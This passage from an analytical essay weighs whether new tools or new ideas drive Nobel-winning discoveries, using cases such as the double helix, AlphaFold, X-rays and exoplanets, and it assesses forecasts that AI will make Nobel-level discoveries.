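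|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mechanism | 1964 | 2012 | 2013 | 49 years |
| Penrose's theorem | 1965 | Stellar orbits from the 1990s, LIGO in 2015, M87 in 2019 | 2020 | 55 years |
| Kobayashi and Maskawa's six quarks | 1973 | 1977 to 2001 | 2008 | 35 years |

Long waits between prediction and observation are typical. Schindler found 14 physics prizes between 1972 and 2024 for discoveries that theorists had predicted. The median time from theory to observation was 38 years, and the median time from observation to prize was 7 years. For the 19 surprise discoveries, a correct explanation typically came within a year of the observation.

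There are exceptions. Superconductivity, for example, was discovered 46 years before anyone had a correct theory of it. The sample also leaves out theories that nobody has confirmed, and Schindler suspects that the committee may favour especially arduous experiments. Even so, an AI system could produce a correct theory of Nobel importance decades before anyone confirmed it, and a forecast based on prize counts would leave it out for just as long.

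### The double helix

Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins won the 1962 medicine prize for discoveries about the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick worked out the double helix at Cambridge in early 1953 by building models. Their most important evidence came from X-ray pictures of DNA fibres that Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling took at King's College London.

In X-ray diffraction, a regular structure scatters a beam into spots whose spacing gives the distances between the structure's repeating parts. Photo 51, which Gosling took under Franklin's supervision in May 1952, shows a clear X shape, the mark of a helix. The King's measurements implied a full turn every 3.4 nanometres and a step of 0.34 nanometres between neighbouring bases, the chemical letters of DNA, or ten steps to a turn. Wilkins showed Watson the picture in January 1953 without Franklin's knowledge.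 In February Max Perutz gave Crick a report from King's that included Franklin's data on the symmetry of the crystalline form. Crick inferred from these data that DNA's two strands run in opposite directions.

Two other contributions came from chemists. Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. Jerry Donohue, who shared an office with Watson and Crick, pointed out that the textbooks showed some of the bases in the wrong form. Using the correct forms, Watson saw that adenine fits thymine and guanine cytosine, and that both pairs have the same width. The pairing explained Chargaff's ratios and suggested how DNA copies itself, because each strand determines the other.

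All this took about five weeks from Watson's first sight of the photograph. Failed attempts show how much the data mattered. In 1951 Watson and Crick had built a model with three strands and the bases on the outside, and Franklin quickly explained why it was wrong. Linus Pauling, one of the best structural chemists of the time, published another wrong three-stranded model in early 1953, using older and poorer X-ray pictures. Franklin's notebooks indicate that she was close to the answer by then. It seems that good measurements made it possible for several people to find the structure, and that Watson and Crick found it first through good reasoning.

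Much of the crucial data was unpublished. A machine that had read every scientific journal published by January 1953 would have had Chargaff's ratios but not Photo 51 or Franklin's measurements. Watson and Crick wrote in their paper that the published X-ray data wasn't enough to test their model rigorously, and Wilkins's group spent years making better measurements that confirmed and refined it. The award therefore covers both classes of work, since Watson and Crick reasoned from existing data and Wilkins was an experimenter. Franklin had died in 1958, before the prize was awarded.

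### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold, whose makers shared the 2024 chemistry prize, is the closest precedent for an AI system that extracts a major result from existing data. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the chain's sequence from DNA, but finding its shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Pushmeet Kohli, head of science at Google DeepMind, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). AlphaFold predicts the position of nearly every atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

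AlphaFold gets many of its clues about a protein's shape from evolution. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are likely to be neighbours, even when they are far apart along the chain. A neural network uses these patterns to build a table of relationships between every pair of amino acids, then adjusts the table to make the distances consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The network then places the amino acids in space, and the program runs the result through it again to improve the prediction. Accuracy drops sharply when the program finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

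The network learned the link between sequence and shape from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that crystallographers founded in 1971 with seven structures. When DeepMind announced its results in November 2020, it said it had trained the network on about 170,000 structures. The model in its 2021 paper used only structures released by the end of April 2018, when the archive held roughly 140,000. DeepMind also trained the network on the network's own most confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

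X-ray crystallography had produced about nine in ten of the structures, often with beams from large particle accelerators called synchrotrons. Most of the others came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes atoms with magnetic fields and radio waves, and a small share came from cryo-electron microscopy. The related sequences came from DNA sequencing machines. Even at $100,000 each, 140,000 structures would have cost $14 billion, over ten times what the NSF had spent on LIGO by 2017. The true cost may be lower, because many entries are variants of previously solved proteins.

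The test that made AlphaFold famous was the fourteenth Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP14, in 2020. Organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Teams receive only the sequences. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 for the hardest group of proteins. It typically placed the protein's backbone within about 1 ångström of its measured position, which is less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

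### Two ways to read the result

AlphaFold suggests that public data can contain a prize-winning result that nobody has found yet. Every team at CASP14 could use the Protein Data Bank, but only DeepMind came close to solving the problem of predicting protein structures. Its first version of AlphaFold had won the 2018 contest but wasn't accurate enough for most scientific uses. The second version needed no structures released after April 2018, so better methods probably explain most of the improvement, though larger collections of sequences may also have helped. By 2018 experimenters had found shapes for only about 150,000 of some 200 million catalogued proteins, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Panic. AI Isn’t Coming to End Scientific Exploration*, and AlphaFold has now predicted shapes for nearly all of them.

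The same article also supports the opposite reading, that AI can be only as good as its data. For instance, logic can't reveal what dark matter is without a physical detector. The article also notes that AlphaFold had difficulty predicting loops, parts of a protein that matter for drug design. Loops are often too flexible for X-ray crystallography to locate well, so the weakness may partly come from the measurements. Undark's *The Nobel Prizes Tell a Story About Scientific Discovery* reports that the prize set off a debate about how much AlphaFold owed to the Protein Data Bank and other earlier work.

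Both readings are right about the history, but the second may exaggerate how much measurement the result required. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold as an open program, OpenFold, and found that training it on 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set, gave nearly the same accuracy early in training as using the full set. The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 structures around 1999. Those structures were less varied than a random sample of today's, and the huge sequence collections and fast chips that AlphaFold also used came later. Even so, the structural data may have been good enough well before anyone knew how to use it.

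### How much unexploited data is there?

Kohli names three things that made protein folding suitable for AI: a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and plenty of training data. Many fields have the first, but fewer have both of the others. The training data for protein folding came from the Protein Data Bank, which has an unusual history. From around 1990, journals increasingly required researchers to deposit their structures in a common format, so thousands of laboratories built one data set without planning to train anything on it.

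New materials are a strong candidate for discovery from existing data. DeepMind trained GNoME on about 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and 28,000 from calculations. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. But stability is only the first requirement for a useful material, and chemists still have to make the promising ones and measure their properties. There is far less existing data about properties such as superconductivity than about structure.

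Genomes offer far more data. DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changing a single letter of human DNA affects the control of genes. These predictions are harder to check than predictions of protein structure. A protein usually has one main shape, but the effect of a DNA change can differ between types of cell, and nobody has measured most combinations of change and cell type.

The Large Hadron Collider has recorded petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data, and both Kohli and Scientific American suggest that AI could find new physics in it. A program has no known examples of an undiscovered particle to learn from, so it has to learn what ordinary collisions look like and search for events that differ. The archive is also incomplete, because the detectors' electronics discard all but a tiny fraction of collisions within moments, and no later analysis can recover the discarded data.

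Brain maps are detailed but cover very little tissue. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google used AI to trace about 150 million connections in a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. The electron microscope images took up more than a petabyte. A whole human brain is roughly a million times larger, so most of the imaging has yet to be done.

Old archives sometimes contain discoveries. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer's team reported the first fast radio burst, a flash from far outside our galaxy, which an Australian telescope had recorded in 2001. Published papers can also contain unnoticed connections. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson saw that one group of papers described effects of fish oil on the blood, while another described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Almost nobody had connected the two. Swanson suggested that the oil might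 help, and a small clinical trial later supported him. Neither discovery has won a Nobel Prize, though fast radio bursts opened a new branch of astronomy.

Data sets as complete as the Protein Data Bank therefore look rare, but researchers can sometimes make a smaller one quickly with ordinary equipment. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used AI to identify the antibiotic halicin had no suitable data set, so it tested about 2,300 molecules on bacteria, trained a network on the results, and then searched a digital library of thousands more.

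## Do new tools cause discoveries, or are they only necessary for them?

A discovery can depend on a tool that did little to bring it about. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall needed a microscope to find *Helicobacter pylori*, but pathologists had already had good microscopes for about a century. Telescopes led to a discovery much sooner. Dutch spectacle makers were producing them in 1608, and by the end of 1611 at least four astronomers in different parts of Europe had independently used them to see sunspots.

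A tool is necessary for a discovery if nobody could have made the discovery without it:

$$P(\text{discovery} \mid \text{no tool}) = 0$$

A tool makes a discovery likely if someone will probably make the discovery soon after the tool appears:

$$P(\text{discovery within a few years} \mid \text{tool}) \approx 1$$

Causing a discovery and being necessary for it are different, and neither implies the other. The telescope wasn't strictly necessary for discovering sunspots, since Chinese astronomers had already recorded large ones with the naked eye, but it clearly caused the burst of sightings in 1610 and 1611. A forecaster mostly needs to know how likely a discovery becomes once the tool exists. If it becomes very likely, better equipment is almost enough by itself to produce discoveries, but otherwise someone still has to notice what the equipment shows.

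### Price, Dyson and Krauss

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made an early case for tools in a 1983 lecture, "Of Sealing Wax and String". According to the Society for the History of Technology, the lecture was about craftsmen "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. Price (1984) applied the theme to science policy in *The science/technology relationship, the craft of experimental science*. He thought that new laboratory techniques tend to come from craft skill, and that theorists then have to explain what the techniques reveal.

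In a talk reproduced in Rickard's *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, the physicist Freeman Dyson named seven revolutions of the past five hundred years that were driven by new concepts (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, and quantum mechanics). He counted about twenty driven by new tools, which would be 74% of the total. These counts are more an impression than a measurement. For example, Dyson classed the double helix as tool-driven because it came from X-ray diffraction, but Watson and Crick worked out the structure by reasoning from other people's images.

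Dyson's more useful idea, quoted in *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century*, is that new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools turn up new things that need explaining. X-rays are a good example, since Röntgen's discovery immediately led to a great deal of new theory, as Wells notes. Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* contrasts Dyson's view with that of Thomas Kuhn, who thought that new ideas drive scientific revolutions. But according to Quotewise, Dyson wrote of Kuhn and Peter Galison, a historian who stressed tools, that "both pictures are true and neither is complete."

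Krauss goes much further in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, arguing that each of more than 750 major discoveries relied on a new method or tool, and that many discoveries are almost inevitable once the tool exists. The best evidence for this is a list of ten tools, each used in at least four later Nobel discoveries. One is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which turns a trace of DNA into millions of copies. Krauss credits it with a part in ten major discoveries. If tools cause discoveries, we would expect a single invention to be followed by a run of discoveries by different people. But a very common tool will also appear in many discoveries that it did little to bring about.

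Krauss also defends tools against Kuhn on the ground that they last. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss found that scientists had never completely abandoned any major method or instrument used across fields. But they had abandoned only 1% of major discoveries, which include theories, so durability is a poor reason for ranking tools above ideas.

### When does a tool count as new?

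Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as tools, so the claim that every discovery used a tool is close to trivial. Krauss finds that 62% of major discoveries used statistical methods, but unremarkable papers use them too. If unsuccessful research also used the same tools, their use can't explain why other research succeeded.

Krauss makes the stronger claim that the tools behind discoveries were new, so the argument depends on what counts as new. *Discovery tools* counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool "was recently developed and applied for the first time to the given problem". The evidence comes from the discovery paper itself, which at least stops a historian from picking any tool that suits the story. But Krauss also counts a method as new if it extends an existing one, combines several, or is borrowed from another field. Most original research does at least one of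 these things or invents a method, since a study that applied familiar methods to a familiar problem in the usual way would rarely discover anything and might not be published.

The natural check would be to apply the same rule to ordinary papers from the same years and journals. The 100% figure for great discoveries would mean very little if 95% of ordinary papers also used a "new" tool, but it would be a strong result if only 30% did. Krauss's published comparisons are between prize-winning tools and other prize-winning discoveries, so they include only successes.

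Krauss argues in the book that theoretical discoveries also depend on tools, even quantum theory, which looks like pure thought. The argument is fair for the theory's beginnings, because Max Planck found his formula of 1900 by fitting new and unusually precise measurements of heat radiation. It is much weaker for Penrose's theorem, where the only tool was mathematics.

### How long does a tool take to produce a discovery?

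If tools cause discoveries, the discoveries should come soon after the tools. Krauss reports that the average gap was 30 years in the 1800s, 21 years in the first half of the 1900s and 10 years in the second half, and that it has since fallen to 6. The gap, or lag, is a simple subtraction:

$$\text{lag} = \text{year of discovery} - \text{year of tool}$$

The hard part of measuring the lag between a tool and a discovery is choosing the tool. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced the first planet around a Sun-like star in 1995. They found it with ELODIE, a spectrograph that had started work in 1993, which gives a lag of 2 years. Counting from the first spectrograph, which Krauss dates to 1859, gives 136 years. A Canadian team led by Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker had been measuring stars with roughly the necessary precision since about 1980, so 15 years is also a reasonable answer. ELODIE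 seems the obvious choice only because it found the planet.

The rule that a tool must be "recently developed" makes this worse. If the person coding a discovery considers only recent tools, long lags between tool and discovery can't appear in the data, however common they are, so a short average lag is partly a product of the rule.

The rule does not by itself explain why the lag shrank, but a growing supply of tools might. Suppose that the number of new tools invented each year grows at a steady rate *g*, and that every tool is equally likely to produce a discovery in any year after its invention. The average age of the tools behind this year's discoveries is then

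$$\text{average lag} = \frac{1}{g}$$

If toolmaking grows by 5% a year, the average lag is 20 years, and if it grows by 10%, the lag is 10 years. The faster growth would halve the lag even if no tool led to discoveries any sooner than before, because scientists would have more new tools to use.

The most recent figure may also be biased toward short lags. Krauss's Nobel sample ends with the 2022 prizes, so it includes a discovery made in 2005 only if that discovery won within 17 years. The average wait over the history of the prizes is 20 years, and it is getting longer, according to *Science's greatest discoverers*. The sample's discoveries since 2000 are therefore ones that committees recognised unusually quickly. These may well be discoveries that other laboratories could check at once because they already had the new tool, and such discoveries would tend to have short lags.

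Some of the shrinkage is probably still real. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces an analysis of inventions, unrelated to prizes, that compares when each one appeared with when someone could first have made it fairly easily. Of the 30 inventions that came more than a century late, 29 date from before 1900. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three quarters came within 10 years of becoming possible. People seem to exploit new possibilities faster than they used to, but that could be because there are far more researchers, who read each other's work within days, and not because tools have become more powerful causes of discovery.

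### Does a new tool explain lucky discoveries?

Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) treats even chance discoveries as evidence that tools make discovery predictable. About one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of serendipity, meaning a valuable find that nobody was looking for. Krauss argues that these finds come from using a powerful new tool for the first time, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. His examples include cells (an improved microscope), X-rays (a discharge tube), the hepatitis B virus (gel diffusion, which makes certain proteins show up as lines in a gel) and a planet discovered in 1995. Tools that extend vision led to the most chance discoveries, followed by tools that separate substances.

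Radio astronomy supports this quite well. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, traces the field to Karl Jansky, who detected radio waves from space while looking for the source of interference on telephone calls. The discoveries that followed produced eight Nobel laureates, many of whom had designed and built their own instruments. Some made their discoveries while looking for something else, and others while exploring without a specific target. Kellermann adds that the designers of big telescopes never predicted the discoveries their telescopes would become known for. If theory had been guiding the work closely, they should have predicted more of them.

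But Kellermann's explanation also includes "the right people", and luck can play a part without new equipment. Yaqub (2016) identified four mechanisms of serendipity, in which a theory, an observer, an error or a network of people leads to the unexpected find. Penicillin famously came from an error, when a mould contaminated one of Alexander Fleming's bacterial cultures in 1928 and killed the bacteria around it. The culture was in a Petri dish, which bacteriologists had been using for about forty years. A coder looking for a newer tool could probably find one in Fleming's laboratory, but it would be odd to say that it caused the discovery.

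### Scientists who had the tool and missed the discovery

Krauss lists X-rays among the surprises triggered by new tools, but having the tool wasn't enough to discover them. Physicists had been experimenting with suitable discharge tubes since the 1870s. In 1890, Arthur Goodspeed and a photographer in Philadelphia accidentally made an X-ray picture of two coins and put it aside as an unexplained blemish. They understood it only after Röntgen announced his discovery nearly six years later.

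*Helicobacter pylori* took longer still. Pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs several times by 1940, but most later doctors took them for contamination because they believed bacteria couldn't live in acid. Warren and Marshall had newer techniques, including flexible endoscopes for taking samples and recently improved ways of growing similar bacteria. These techniques helped a good deal, but they don't explain why so many people who had already seen the bacteria considered them unimportant.

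Krauss argues that in such cases the particular scientist matters less than the tool, because several people with the same tool can make the same discovery. Krauss also says that the odds of a serendipitous breakthrough are zero before its tool exists. Even if both claims are true, we still don't know the odds once the tool exists. Estimating them requires counting the tools that never led to a discovery, and a sample of great discoveries leaves those out. Krauss acknowledges part of this problem, writing that many new methods don't survive and that we see only those that appear in publications.

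### Which comes first, the tool or the theory?

Physicists probably wouldn't have built LIGO without general relativity, or the Large Hadron Collider without some theory of what it might find. If theory determines which tools people build, then a tool is only a step between an idea and its confirmation.

Krauss replies that the most productive tools came from dissatisfaction with earlier tools, and generally from applied researchers rather than theorists. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope couldn't measure small enough particles. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by moving them through a fluid with an electric field, to get around the limits of the ultracentrifuge. Ernst Ruska's work supports Krauss's argument even more strongly than Krauss suggests. Ruska recalled in his Nobel lecture that he hadn't heard of the theory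 that electrons behave as waves when he began working on the electron microscope. He said the theory disappointed him at first, because he thought the waves would blur his images as light waves do.

In other entries on the same list, theory came first. Max von Laue, a theorist, reasoned that if X-rays were very short waves and the atoms in crystals formed regular rows, a crystal should scatter X-rays into a pattern. Two colleagues then did the experiment. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, relies on stimulated emission, which Einstein predicted in 1917.

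Krauss's cost figures also suggest that ideas were often what was missing. He rates six of the ten tools as costing under $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. According to Krauss, Kary Mullis, who invented PCR, recalled that a test tube, some basic chemicals and a way of heating them were enough. Biochemists had all of these well before the 1980s, so although PCR caused a great many discoveries, it came about mainly because someone thought of it.

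*Revolutions in Chemistry* gives an account between Krauss's and a theory-led one. From the mid-1940s, physical chemists invented instruments to solve particular research problems, not to sell to other laboratories. They recognised a need, built a prototype, tested it and used it in their own research. In this account, a question leads to a tool, which then provides answers, including some to questions nobody had asked. Researchers can have a question without a grand theory, so Krauss could be right that theorists seldom build tools but wrong that tools come before ideas.

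In physics, theory often preceded discovery, as it did for 14 of the 33 prize-winning discoveries in Schindler's sample. The order can be a matter of judgement. The 1975 prize was for work on the shape of atomic nuclei, and observations had prompted James Rainwater's theory of that shape. But Schindler classed the prize as theory first, because the committee honoured Aage Bohr's theory and Ben Mottelson's part in confirming it, and left out the earlier observations. The argument made by Price, Dyson and Krauss is strongest for the other 19 discoveries, which came as surprises.

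### What the prizes leave out

All of this evidence depends on what prize committees chose to reward. Committees may find it easier to reward a tool than a finding, because they can judge a tool by how many laboratories use it, without settling any dispute about nature. If so, the prizes exaggerate the importance of tools. But they can also understate it, since there is no Nobel Prize for statistics and Ronald Fisher's statistical methods are among Krauss's ten most productive tools.

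The limit of three laureates could make prize records overstate or understate the role of instruments. It suits a technique with one obvious inventor, such as PCR, much better than a finding that emerged from a dozen laboratories. It also suits large instruments poorly. LIGO had about a thousand members, and three of them won. Thousands of experimenters found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, but the prize went to two theorists, so a discovery that needed one of the most expensive instruments ever built is recorded as a prize for theory. Such cases may become more common. *Big and Small* (2010) compares ten Nobel-winning astronomical discoveries and finds that large facilities mattered more in the later ones, although the ratings of scale are subjective.

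If tools cause discoveries, more toolmaking should lead to more discoveries. We can't use the Nobel Prizes to test this prediction either, because the number awarded each year doesn't rise when scientists make more discoveries.

### Evidence from three million papers

Evidence from ordinary papers doesn't depend on the prize committees' choices. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, analysed 3.1 million papers published between 1980 and 2019, drawn from five citation levels ranging from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. They trained a program on 180,454 titles and abstracts from ten pairs of journals. Each pair matched a methods journal, similar to *Nature Methods*, with a general journal in the same field, such as neuroscience or microbiology. The program learned which words distinguished the two and then labelled all the other papers. The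 rise in methods papers from 20% to 40% is based on those labels.

The direction of the change is believable, given the spread of computers, DNA sequencing and digital instruments over those decades, but its size is less certain. Some of the "methods" journals are doubtful examples. The one for astronomy, the *Astrophysical Journal Supplement Series*, publishes many catalogues of data. When the researchers asked the language model GPT-5 to sort the papers without examples, it agreed with the journal labels only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. They took this as a reason to prefer their own program, which scored 94%, but it could equally mean that the labels don't quite match what most people would call a methods paper.

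Among the most-cited papers, the share of methods papers rose by 0.11 percentage points a year until 1988 and then by 3.42 points a year until 1991, or about ten points in three years. Some of that jump may be an artifact of the data. Web of Science, the main source, only began to include authors' abstracts routinely in 1991, and a program that searches for methods vocabulary will find more of it when abstracts are included. Krauss and colleagues report leaving out fewer than 3% of papers for lack of a title, abstract or date. If that holds for the 1980s, the added abstracts don't explain the jump. Their second database, Scopus, doesn't go back far enough to check.

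Even at face value, the study shows that scientists publish more methods, not that the methods lead to discoveries. Methods papers made up 30% to 50% of papers at every citation level, including the least-cited 1%. The sample contained more than 900,000 methods papers, while 149 method discoveries won Nobel Prizes in 122 years. The comparison is unfair to most new methods, which are small improvements that nobody expected to win a prize, but it does show how rarely a new method leads to a major discovery.

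Lutz Bornmann, one of the three researchers, also reviewed Krauss's book for *Scientometrics*, so he was not a complete outsider. Krauss lists another specialist review in *Metascience*, Batllori's *Methods as the hidden engine of science*.

### Discoveries that a tool made likely

New tools cause some discoveries but are only necessary for others. A practical test is whether other people with the same tool made the same discovery. The tool made the discovery likely if several of them soon did, or were about to, but only made it possible if they had the tool for years and missed the evidence in their own results.

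| Discovery | Tool | How long scientists had had it | What others with the tool did | Role of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots, 1610–11 | Telescope | About 2 years | At least four observers saw them independently | Made it likely |
| DNA double helix, 1953 | Sharper X-ray pictures of DNA | Under a year | Franklin was close to the answer | Made it likely |
| Pictures from locating single molecules, 2006 | Proteins that light can switch on | 4 years | Three groups published in the same year | Made it likely |
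| Planet around a Sun-like star, 1995 | Precise spectrographs | About 15 years | One team watched other stars; another had planets in its data | Between the two |
| X-rays, 1895 | Discharge tubes | About 20 years | At least one pair made an X-ray picture and ignored it | Permitted it |
| *Helicobacter pylori*, 1982 | Microscopes and stains | Many decades | Several saw the bacteria and dismissed them | Permitted it |

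In the first three rows, people either saw the new thing as soon as they looked or already knew what they were looking for. In the last two, the evidence looked like a blemish or contradicted something experts believed. More equipment would have done little to speed up those discoveries, but closer attention to the existing evidence might have brought them forward by years.

The planet's discovery was a bit of both. Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler had been measuring nearby stars from California since 1987, but they expected giant planets to take years to orbit their stars, as Jupiter does, so they were in no hurry to analyse the data. The planet that Mayor and Queloz found orbits in four days. Marcy and Butler confirmed it within about a week of the announcement, went back to their own measurements, and by January 1996 had found two more planets in them.

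## What do forecasts of Nobel-level AI discovery assume?

Forecasts of Nobel-level AI discovery assume different roles for the AI, and many don't specify which. The AI could reason over existing knowledge, as Don Swanson did with the papers on fish oil. It could direct experiments, choosing what to test and learning from the results while people or robots do the physical work. Or it could invent the tools that later discoveries depend on. Reasoning needs no new equipment until someone has to test the conclusion. A forecast that AI will invent tools has to assume that it can also shorten delays like those that held up LIGO for 43 years.

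### Forecasts that leave the method open

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Among respondents, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey took place in August 2026 and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now, so they differ mainly on how fast it will improve.

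The result is about AI's ability to make a Nobel-level discovery, so a person could say yes without expecting AI to have made one by 2030, let alone a prize committee to have recognized it. "Nobel-level discovery" also covers both a theorem about black holes and a new kind of microscope, so two people who agreed may have pictured very different things.

Anthropic's staff know more than the public about models still in development, but they have a financial interest in AI doing well, and their own work may mislead them. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff say a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Much of the staff's work is probably software, which a programmer can test in seconds, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow.

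Ross King, who built one of the first robot scientists, gave a much wider range. He told the news agency AFP in 2025 that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether this would take 10 years or 50.

Anthropic also made a forecast about ability, telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel winners' intellectual abilities in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. But such ability doesn't guarantee a discovery. Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist, got the structure of DNA wrong without good X-ray pictures.

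### Is Amodei's forecast mainly about reasoning?

The most detailed argument for fast progress is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicted that "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

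Amodei expects AI to do experimental work as well as the pure thought that phrase suggests. He says the most common misconception he meets is that AI is merely a way to analyse data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do. It would design experiments and run them, either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. It would also invent new methods and measurement techniques.

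Tools are central to Amodei's argument. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that these discoveries are often broad measuring tools or techniques for intervening precisely in living things. His examples include CRISPR, the basis of the gene-editing method that won a Nobel Prize in 2020, and optogenetics, which won two years after he wrote. In a footnote he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought science depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". He agrees with Dyson and Krauss on this point.

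Amodei's "more than half" is a guess about how much later work depended on a discovery. It is far above the 8% of recent medicine prizes that went to tools, but that figure counts only prizes in medicine, and many of biology's tools win theirs in chemistry.

Amodei then guesses that powerful AI could make these key discoveries at least ten times as often. Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives his 50 to 100 years of progress. But the multiplication works only if the rest of biology speeds up as much. Suppose that the key discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. Each year would then bring

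$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5 \text{ years of progress}$$

That comes to about 28 to 55 years' worth in 5 to 10 years, which only just reaches his range. Amodei answers that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the key discoveries. This seems reasonable for DNA sequencing, which gave thousands of laboratories new work almost at once, but it is harder to believe of research that has to follow patients for years.

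He gives three reasons for thinking that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries:

- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many of them could have come years earlier.
- They often come from small projects that few people thought promising, rather than from massive funding.

The last reason fits Krauss's estimate that six of the ten most productive tools cost under $1,000 to develop. The first is weaker, because repeated success could also come from a well-equipped laboratory and good students. All three rely on records of successful discoveries, which leave out clever people with small budgets who found nothing.

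The argument that discoveries could have come earlier relies heavily on CRISPR, which is a less convincing example than it looks. Amodei writes that this part of the bacterial immune system had been known since the 1980s, and that people took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they didn't know that the repeats belonged to an immune system. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. An experiment confirmed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. Biologists therefore took about five years to get from knowing what CRISPR does to using it as a tool. Much of the earlier delay was probably because there weren't yet enough viral DNA sequences to compare, although a more curious person might have looked sooner.

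Amodei notes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people years. He also names poor data and the complexity of living things as obstacles. Because of these limits, he forecasts a speedup of only about tenfold. Making 100 years of progress in one year would require animal experiments and new microscope designs to work the first time, and he is very sceptical of that. He argues that experiments and hardware design involve an unavoidable delay, and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn "things that can't be deduced logically".

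He expects AI to get around some of these limits eventually, for instance by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator or by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. He also thinks most of the key discoveries are independent, so AI could work on many at once. That is why he is open to AI producing 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but not 100 years of progress in one year.

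"Mainly reasoning" therefore describes fairly well what Amodei thinks is in short supply, but it is an unfair description of what he expects AI to do. He is betting that most undiscovered biological tools are missing because nobody clever enough has thought of them yet, and that building them is comparatively quick. PCR and Stefan Hell's microscope fit that assumption well. Cryo-electron microscopy fits it badly because good detectors took a long time to arrive. LIGO fits it worst, but the tenfold estimate is for biology, where few tools are that big.

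In September 2026, after Anthropic confirmed that it had its own biology lab, Amodei said that Claude might one day run the equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

### What Nobel laureates expect

*Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), a Times Higher Education article, reports the views of several laureates at the Lindau meeting, an annual gathering of prizewinners and young scientists. The optimists talked mostly about experiments. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 chemistry prize, said that AI had progressed from a junior research assistant to a colleague. He predicted that all experiments will be automatic in less than 10 years, with graduate students designing them at computers and robots carrying them out. Under this forecast, people would still supply many of the ideas. Craig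 Mello, a 2006 medicine laureate, went further and suggested that AI might ultimately run entire research programmes without people, especially if it had a robot body.

Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize for metal–organic frameworks, used ChatGPT in his laboratory to help develop a crystal. His team gave it a page and a half on crystal chemistry and the accuracy checks they needed. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but the team would never have thought of a few of them. After two weeks and three rounds of experiments, they had a material more crystalline than any reported before. Yaghi said that developing such a crystal used to take 3 to 10 years.

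This is one story from an enthusiast, about a type of material his field already knew how to make and measure, but it suggests that better choices can save a lot of time when the equipment already exists. Yaghi still doesn't expect AI to matter more than people in Nobel-winning research during his lifetime.

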